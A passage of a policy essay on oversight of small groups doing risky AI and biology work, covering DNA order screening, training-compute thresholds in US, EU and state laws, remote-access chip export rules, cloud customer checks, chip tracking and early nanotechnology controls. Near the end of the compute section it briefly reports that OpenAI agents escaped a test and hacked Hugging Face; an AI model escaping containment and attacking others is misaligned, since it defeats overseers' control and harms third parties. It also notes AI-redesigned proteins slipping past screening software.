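Gammack wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* as the head of one of these suppliers. Software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that companies developed such software in the mid-2000s, after the synthesis of poliovirus had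 shown the danger, and used it voluntarily.

Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage because the checks cost money and delay orders, and a supplier that skips them may win the business. Gammack therefore wants the government to regulate his own industry. In June 2026 the heads of several American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

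US policy so far works through research funding. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy to replace a weaker framework from 2024, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
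- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.
- Screening systems must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university, but it doesn't affect four people who pay for their own supplies, because the policy doesn't cover private buyers. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but they aren't required to.

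*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, describes biosecurity specialists' qualified support for the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether the agency in charge would get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy leaves out machines already in use and that scientists have other ways of altering DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

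Two bills would extend the screening duty to all American suppliers, whoever their customers are. One, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The other went to a House committee at the end of August and was still there in the autumn, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). California has also been considering a bill.

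Britain and the European Union appear to have had no binding duty in force by late 2026 either. The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers in December 2025, as part of a wider biotechnology law that the European Parliament and the member states must approve. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

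Even if every supplier had to screen orders, the screening software would need constant updates. In October 2025 researchers reported that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past it, although they had not shown that the designs would be dangerous. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the software's suppliers sent out fixes before the paper appeared. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a statement from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) say they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want it to remain unclear which suppliers would let a bad order through. This secrecy is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to judge how well the system works.

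Screening DNA orders is a much better way to decide whom to watch than licensing data. It covers people who order DNA, and records what they bought instead of what they read or computed. An innocent scientist may still have to explain an order to a stranger, and the FBI may hear about it.

These rules would not apply to the molecules from the 2021 experiment, which contain no DNA. Many companies make chemicals to order. The 2022 paper on the experiment described that trade as "poorly regulated, with few if any checks", King's College London reported.

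## Legal thresholds on training compute

DNA screening starts when somebody places an order, but the main AI laws apply much earlier, when a developer trains a model, and only if the training uses enough computing. A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which the developer acquires legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities or reporting accidents. Legislators like thresholds because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed them, while nobody can yet predict the model's capabilities as reliably.

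The sum is simple. For each token in the training data (a word or part of a word), a language model performs about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So the total is roughly:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 is therefore above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below California's threshold of 10^26, while DeepSeek-V3 is below both.

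### The laws and their numbers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first well-known threshold, at 10^26 FLOP. Companies that planned to train a model with more compute than that had to tell the Commerce Department and share their safety test results. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required owners of clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more to report them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

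The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

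The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and information from a developer and evaluate a model through remote access or the source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply from August 2025 and the enforcement powers from August 2026.

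These powers give officials little control over a small group. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market or into use. Four people adapting an open-weight model therefore have no duties under the Act while they work on it. If they released the result, they would still probably not count as its developer. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat those who modify a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Using a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would take eight H100s about 11 years.

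California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and aims to collect evidence for future laws.

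New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same two figures as amended. It allows 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The table shows how long a single eight-chip machine would take to reach each threshold and how much the rental would cost, using the efficiency and the lower October 2026 price assumed earlier for small experiments.

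| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Time on eight H100s | Rental cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, biological models | 10^23 | 1 year | $190,000 | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 100 years | $19 million | In force |
| US order, other models | 10^26 | 1,000 years | $190 million | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 1,000 years | $190 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 1,000 years | $190 million | Due in January 2027 |

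Half of the innovations that Barnett traced needed no more than about 10^21 FLOP. The American thresholds are 100,000 times higher than that, and the European one is 10,000 times higher. A researcher could also repeat such an experiment 100,000 times without taking on any legal duties, because the thresholds apply to each model separately. The revoked biological threshold is the only one in the table that a group with one machine could reach, given enough time.

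### Washington's voluntary scheme

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president signed an order creating a programme that lets companies give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials completed the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses a compute threshold.

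Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the White House had decided to leave open-weight models out of US tests. Officials told American companies about the decision at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The decision came shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of several Chinese open models that rival the best American ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others in the industry argued that open models improve security.

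For small groups, this exemption probably matters more than any of the numerical thresholds. After release, the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor how people use it or shut their accounts, as the developer of a closed model can, so the weeks before release are the last chance to discover that the model is dangerous and hold it back. A voluntary programme might have achieved little with Chinese developers anyway, since they could have declined to take part.

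Six large companies have also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists their four promises:

- to monitor what their models can do and how they behave
- to give an internal team the authority to see that this happens
- to have an outside auditor check the work
- to have an independent committee of the board oversee it all

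The commentary broadly supports the document and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a signatory that broke its commitments. But it raises the concern that a new company could reach the frontier and decline to sign, and it objects that smaller firms had no say in rules that may one day bind them. The commitment is even less relevant to an informal group, which has no board and hasn't signed it.

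### How fast a threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold covers less over time because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, since some of the gain comes from better data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on a common scale of capability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year, compared with the roughly threefold suggested by earlier work.

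If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it takes log(*A*/*B*) / log *g* years to fall from *A* to *B*. Going from 10^26 to 10^23 is a thousandfold fall, so at sixfold a year it takes log 1,000 / log 6, or 3.9 years.

| Yearly gain | 10^26 falls to 10^25 | 10^26 falls to 10^23 | 10^26 falls to 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
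| Sixtyfold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

The last row comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post about how quickly developers can match a capability level that others have already reached. A commenter objected that the estimate relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have compensated for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute. Later models can easily be more efficient than these. Catching up with an efficient company would presumably take longer, so sixtyfold is better read as an upper extreme than as a forecast.

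On the middle estimate, a capability that takes a $190 million training run today would take a year on one eight-chip machine by late 2030. Cheaper chips would bring the date forward. Gundlach and colleagues assume in *Meek Models* that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. Combined with the middle estimate, that would cut the cost of the run a thousandfold in a little over three years. But prices sometimes rise, as Nebius's did in October 2026.

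The calculation is probably too pessimistic for small training runs because some of the most valuable methods help large runs far more than small ones, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs showed. Applying the gain measured at the frontier year after year to ever smaller runs therefore gives a date that is too early. However, a small developer can recreate some of a bigger model's abilities with little compute by training a model on the bigger model's answers, a process called distillation.

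Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, and the AI Act lets the Commission do so without a new law. But if training compute requirements fell sixfold a year, the threshold would have to drop to 7.7×10^22 FLOP by 2030 to still cover everything that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Eight H100s can do more than that in a year, so the threshold would also cover university laboratories and start-ups that do no frontier work. Officials would have to watch thousands of harmless projects to have a chance of finding the few dangerous ones, and a group that wanted to stay hidden still wouldn't report itself.

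### Leading models below the line

Even frontier models may already fall below the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

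California's law requires a safety report with each new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the Claude models in question fall below that threshold, the requirement does not apply to them. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could legally choose not to publish them for models below the threshold.

Kaplan also writes that public estimates of his company's training compute have typically been too high. If specialists misjudge the compute of one of the best-known AI companies, a government that suspects a developer of crossing the threshold has little evidence except the developer's own figures, though the AI Office can demand those.

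The disclosure alarmed some people who hope to control AI through compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on counting compute, and noted that the totals include the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 FLOP, and that a developer using the newest methods could match it with about 10^26. The threshold may therefore fail to identify the most advanced models. But if his guess is right, training one would still take a single eight-chip machine a thousand years, which puts it out of reach for someone working at home.

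Training compute is also a weaker guide to what a model can do than it used to be. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several countries were based on the assumption that capability would come from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. Compute used to run a model does not count towards a training threshold, however much it improves the model's answers.

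OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Such a limit would account for improvements in training methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But pretraining loss does not reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A secret model's loss is also at least as hard for an outsider to measure as its compute.

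### The case for leaving small groups out

Legislators deliberately set the thresholds high enough to exclude small groups. A duty that applies to only a dozen companies doesn't reduce anyone else's privacy, and it spares students and start-ups the paperwork. A high threshold requires officials to watch fewer innocent people than almost any other policy tool would.

Its defenders can also argue that new dangers will appear first in the largest models, so that governments can study them there and prepare before small groups catch up. That depends on how long catching up takes. Gundlach and colleagues work from a published formula that relates loss to training compute *C*:

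loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

This formula gives a loss of 2.29 at 10^21 FLOP, 1.99 at 10^23 and 1.80 at 10^26. The loss cannot fall below 1.7, so each extra dollar the leaders spend lowers it by less. In the model, better methods and chips let a fixed budget buy 3.9 times as much effective compute each year, while the leaders also increase their spending 3.6-fold each year. Even so, the gap in loss between the leaders and a developer with a small fixed budget peaks about three years after that budget was enough to train a leading model, and then shrinks. With an older, flatter formula, the gap peaks after about ten years.

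Those dates deserve little weight. When Gundlach and colleagues compared real models by size, the gap in test scores seemed constant or growing, though they call the data inconclusive. They find that the leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks with many steps, where small errors add up. The Sonnet models show that a negligible difference in loss can go with a real difference in ability.

Still, a small group can do harm once it reaches a dangerous capability, even if it remains behind the leaders. The leaders' progress beyond that point helps only if they use it for defence. Anthropic attempted this in April 2026, when it gave selected partners its Mythos model, which is good at finding security holes in software, so that they could repair their systems before others had the same tool.

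The erosion table suggests that such a head start might last about four years if the small group trains its own model. The real head start is probably much shorter, because the group could instead use an open-weight model, and in late 2025 these were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The cost of running a model also falls faster than the cost of training one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of the largest model a fixed budget can run grows about ninefold a year. High thresholds are therefore easiest to defend where somebody tests large open-weight models before release. The AI Act requires such testing above 10^25 FLOP, because its concessions to open-source developers do not extend to models with systemic risk.

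### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI models instead of the models themselves. A law might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a certain sum. They count five to ten such companies in the United States and compare the approach to American regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly.

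SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Critics complained that it would cover more ordinary developers as computing got cheaper, so the bill's sponsors added a minimum training cost of $100 million. A compute threshold can cover harmless developers as chips get cheaper and, at the same time, miss capable models as better methods reduce the compute they need.

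Regulating companies deals with both problems fairly well. The rules would cover Anthropic's models however much compute their training used, and auditors already check the accounts that record a company's spending. The rules could also cover things that no threshold on a model can capture, such as how a company protects unpublished methods and whether its own staff could sabotage its safety systems. Better protection could indirectly limit small groups by leaving them fewer stolen methods and weights to work with, but it would not affect methods that companies publish or weights that they give away.

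This approach also has gaps. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own a large part of the rest and would certainly be covered, but plenty of capacity remains for a newcomer to rent. California's test of $500 million in revenue would exempt a start-up with billions from investors but few customers from the stricter duties, whereas a test based on spending would cover it.

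No version of the idea covers four people who spend a few thousand dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose it for the most advanced systems and leave narrow models and criminal uses of AI to other laws.

Reporting laws may require little even of a well-known company. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

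In November a state panel recommended much stronger rules. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, licensed auditors and emergency power to shut down dangerous models. None of this is law yet. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the plan would also let the state cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. Such a cap would limit research directly, which no training threshold does. But officials could enforce it only where they already have auditors, and a group running a few agents on its own chips would have none.

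## Chip licences and checks on cloud customers

A group that runs AI agents must either buy chips or rent them from a cloud company, so governments can regulate the seller or the cloud company instead of the researcher. The United States took a large step in this direction with an export rule that came into force on 19 November 2026.

American export controls have kept the most advanced AI chips out of China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to 2009, when the government advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet the demand. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of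 the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets out a new rule meant to close the gap.

### Who needs a licence

A supplier that wants to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States has to work through four steps.

1. It finds out whether the data centre serves companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent company, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes. These include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
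2. If so, it adds up the computing power that all these companies can use there. Above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the supplier needs a licence, and the Bureau decides each application on its merits.
3. To show that it did not know of such customers, the supplier must obtain details of the data centre's own know-your-customer checks. These must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers.
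4. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships anything.

The last step gives American officials some influence over data centres they have no right to enter, because a centre that refuses to answer may get no more chips.

A data centre that starts serving listed companies above the limit after it has received its chips must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The rule also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users are exempt.

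### A limit of about 750 chips

Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a data centre would need 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, to exceed a combined score of 12 million.

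The law firm WilmerHale calls this threshold "notably low" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025, but nobody enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold is low for a company that wants to train a leading model, but the eight H100s that were enough for about half of Barnett's innovations score 126,656 units, or 1% of the threshold.

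The rule limits how much computing power the listed companies can use at once, not how long they use it. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 757 H100s would perform 10^21 operations in under an hour. They could match DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. A Chinese company can therefore do a lot of research without anyone needing a licence. It could apparently also rent more chips from a second, unconnected provider, because the Bureau adds up sites only if they are linked and share their work. An older control partly covers this gap, since the Bureau now interprets it as applying wherever a listed company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

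The rule does not cover small domestic groups, and its drafters did not intend it to. It does not apply to four people in Ohio who rent eight chips from an American cloud company, both because they have no tie to a listed country and because the chips have never left the United States. Nor does it apply to four people in Lyon. The supplier has to ask who owns the customer but hardly needs to ask what the customer is working on.

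The rule may still affect small customers abroad. A data centre's operator cannot say whether anyone in China controls any of its customers without asking all of them, so a start-up in São Paulo that rents one machine may have to show who its shareholders are.

### Enforcing the rule

Investigations are slow even when the suspect is a company with premises and business records. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the official chronology in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited Megaspeed's premises with the Singapore police. The criminal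 investigation was still open in November 2026.

The Bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale finds it notable that the Bureau went ahead with the rule anyway, and doubts that existing law supports all of it.

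### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

A rule that covered small users would have to apply to ordinary cloud accounts. The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do, and report any they knew were training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department could also have barred particular foreigners, or whole countries, from American cloud services.

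VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, lists what a provider would have had to keep on file:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number
- how the customer pays, and from what source
- the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, and when
- for a company, the person who really owns or controls it

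The identity checks applied to rentals of any size. They covered even free trial accounts, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), so a foreigner renting eight chips for an afternoon would have had to provide identification. The definition of a cloud service was also broad. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it included proxy services and the systems that translate website names into numerical addresses, neither of which is useful for training a model.

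The proposal did not formally apply to American customers, but a provider has to find out which of its customers are foreign, and it can hardly do that without asking all of them.

The part about AI training depended on providers knowing what their customers were doing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their models. Providers would then not have to look into customers' work, but a group with something to hide would lie.

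The proposal seems to have stalled. The comment period closed in April 2024, and VOVE ID wrote in May 2026 that there was still no final rule. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty, although the identity checks rested on an earlier order from his first term. The US government has instead required customer checks through export licences. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), Chinese buyers of the chips it allows into China must screen their own customers for unauthorised remote users.

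### Following the chips

Checks on cloud customers miss people who own their hardware. To cover these owners, a government would need to know where chips are and who has them.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check whether exported chips have ended up in a forbidden country. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have a year to impose it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a March version of the bill that allows "periodic" audits, and objects that inspections must be unannounced because an owner who knows the date can move the chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century.

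The most promising way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster to make the chip look closer.

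The chip industry's trade association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman who supports the bill that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

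CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that combining timed signals with physical inspections would be affordable and would give investigators leads. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. An owner can presumably disconnect a chip from the internet, and an inspector then has to go and look for it.

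The method has a more basic limitation for small groups. A circle 400 kilometres in radius contains too many homes to show which one holds a server, and a server that someone bought lawfully and keeps at home is in a permitted location anyway. The bill also covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not apply to a server that stayed in the United States.

One of CSET's recommendations comes closer to what monitoring small groups would require. Under it, a single body would record the intended location of every tracked chip, even after the chip had changed hands several times. If extended to domestic sales, this would amount to a chip registry, and second-hand dealers would have to report their sales to it. Malaysia is taking a partial step towards this. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use,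 according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Some treaty proposals also include registries.

A registry meant to catch small groups would be very large, because the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents would fill two million eight-chip machines. Car registration works partly because police can read number plates in the street, but a server in a spare bedroom is out of public view. The registry would also initially lack every chip sold before it opened, and an entry would show who owned a machine but not what it was computing.

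Chips could in principle record that themselves, at least roughly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 such mechanisms, notes that H100s already contain counters for the operations they perform. But they are meant for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If compute requirements kept falling sixfold a year, a given capability would need roughly 19,000 times less compute after five and a half years, the shortest time in that estimate.

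### What banks' reports yield and cost

Banks have checked their customers for decades, so their experience gives some idea of what to expect from checks on cloud customers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks identify their customers and report large cash transactions and suspicious activity to the Treasury. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury's financial crimes office received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000.

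Investigators use only a small share of the reports that banks file. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked at about 5% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018. Among those that kept track, the median bank received follow-up from law enforcement on 4% of its suspicious activity reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and its figure leaves out reports that an investigator read without contacting the bank.

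The reports are more useful once investigators have a suspect, because they can quickly learn a lot about a named person from the files. The US tax authority says that in more than 85% of the cases its criminal investigators recently recommended for prosecution, the main suspect already appeared in a bank report. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since banks file about 25 million reports a year and many innocent people must appear in them too.

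The 19 banks spent about $2.4 billion a year on this work and employed about 14,000 people for it. In a 2020 GAO study, the smallest banks spent about 2% of their operating costs on compliance, while the largest spent less than 1%.

GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of the risk of money laundering. A bank can face a heavy fine for keeping a bad customer but usually faces none for turning away a good one, so it has good reason to be cautious. A cloud company under similar rules would have the same reason to refuse a student from Tehran, or anyone whose papers took too long to check. Even a small amount of checking would use up the profit on a $1,900 rental.

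I expect checks on small cloud customers to yield less than the banks' reports do. Banks know what to look for, such as a string of deposits just under $10,000, because investigators have been convicting money launderers for a long time. Nobody has a comparable record of people caught doing dangerous AI research. Cloud companies also have no equivalent of the list of known pathogens that DNA suppliers check orders against.

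Software can help a little. Ansari reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has properly tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. But many customers of cloud services that rent out AI chips are training AI models, and nearly all of them are harmless, so recognising training does little to identify the harmful ones.

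### Checking everyone who rents chips

Universal checks raise privacy concerns because they would create records on students, academics, hobbyists and small companies, who make up most renters of a few chips. A log of when and where they worked and how many chips they used could reveal to a competitor that a start-up was preparing a new model, or to a government that a critic abroad was analysing leaked documents. Thieves might steal the records, and American officials might get them fairly easily, because the US constitution gives only limited protection to records that companies hold about their customers.

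People who know that renting chips puts their name on a list may also give up lawful projects, particularly in fields such as computer security, where a defender's experiments resemble an attacker's. No one seems to have measured how common this would be.

Supporters of customer checks usually answer that only large customers would face them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would intrude little on customers' privacy, since providers already keep these counts for billing. At 40% efficiency, a 10^21 FLOP experiment takes about 700 chip-hours on H100s, compared with about 700,000 to reach a tenth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

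High cut-offs therefore exempt small users, including those officials most want to find, just as high training thresholds do. A much lower cut-off would cover students and start-ups again, and a customer could still stay below it by dividing the work among several providers. Congress made it a crime to split cash deposits similarly to avoid bank reporting rules, and a bank can at least recognise the pattern in its own accounts. But to notice a customer who used three cloud companies, somebody would have to combine the records of all three, which would create the central database that privacy advocates fear most.

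Another safeguard would leave the records with each provider and let officials see them only with a court order. Officials could not browse everyone's accounts, but they would still have a name and a payment record to follow after an attack or a tip. This seems to me the best available compromise for small rentals, provided that companies delete the records after a fixed time. However, a judge would want a reason to suspect a particular customer before issuing an order, so officials would still need another way to learn that the group existed.

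## Nanotechnology: proposed controls and the reporting schemes that followed

Governments can also try to find small groups by asking them to register. Several have done this in nanotechnology, an industry of mostly small firms of which no complete list existed, so their experience gives some idea of how many firms reply.

The word "nanotechnology" covers both molecular manufacturing and nanomaterials, which are very different. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products atom by atom with programmable machines, usually called assemblers. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Nanomaterials are substances with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They are on sale in paints, sunscreens, electronics and stain-resistant clothing.

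Writers on assemblers feared new weapons and machines that copy themselves without limit, while officials dealing with nanomaterials worried that some might be toxic. Governments wrote reporting rules only for nanomaterials, so the rules were not meant to catch anyone building a weapon.

### Early plans for regulating assemblers

David Forrest wrote one of the early plans for controlling nanotechnology in 1989, for a course on law and technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He cited estimates that the first molecular assembler would be built between 2000 and 2030. He rejected a worldwide ban because researchers could easily hide the work in small laboratories. A ban would also have to cover a large share of science, since chemistry, protein engineering and microscopy might all lead to an assembler. He proposed controls that would tighten as the danger approached and loosen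 once there were defences.

1. Before anyone builds an assembler, experts write safety standards and the government sets up an agency to enforce them.
2. Once an assembler exists, inspectors work permanently at the most important sites and visit the others. They are well paid and work in rotating teams, which makes them harder to bribe.
3. When engineers have developed sealed laboratories that let nothing out except information, researchers can experiment freely inside them and most of the close monitoring ends.
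4. When an automated defence against hostile machines is in place, assemblers can become widely available.

Inspectors would know where to go because developers would have to give advance notice, as American makers of new chemicals do. Forrest expected the threat of penalties to persuade most developers to comply. He suggested that a separate national security task force might have to search for secret projects, but he did not explain how it would find them.

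His argument against a ban is hard to reconcile with his inspection plan. He opposes a ban on the grounds that the research is easy to hide in a small laboratory, but his plan assumes that there will be only a few critical sites or that the government will pay for a great many inspectors. Early research may be easy to hide while the final steps take a large team, but then a ban on the final steps would also be easier to check than he allowed.

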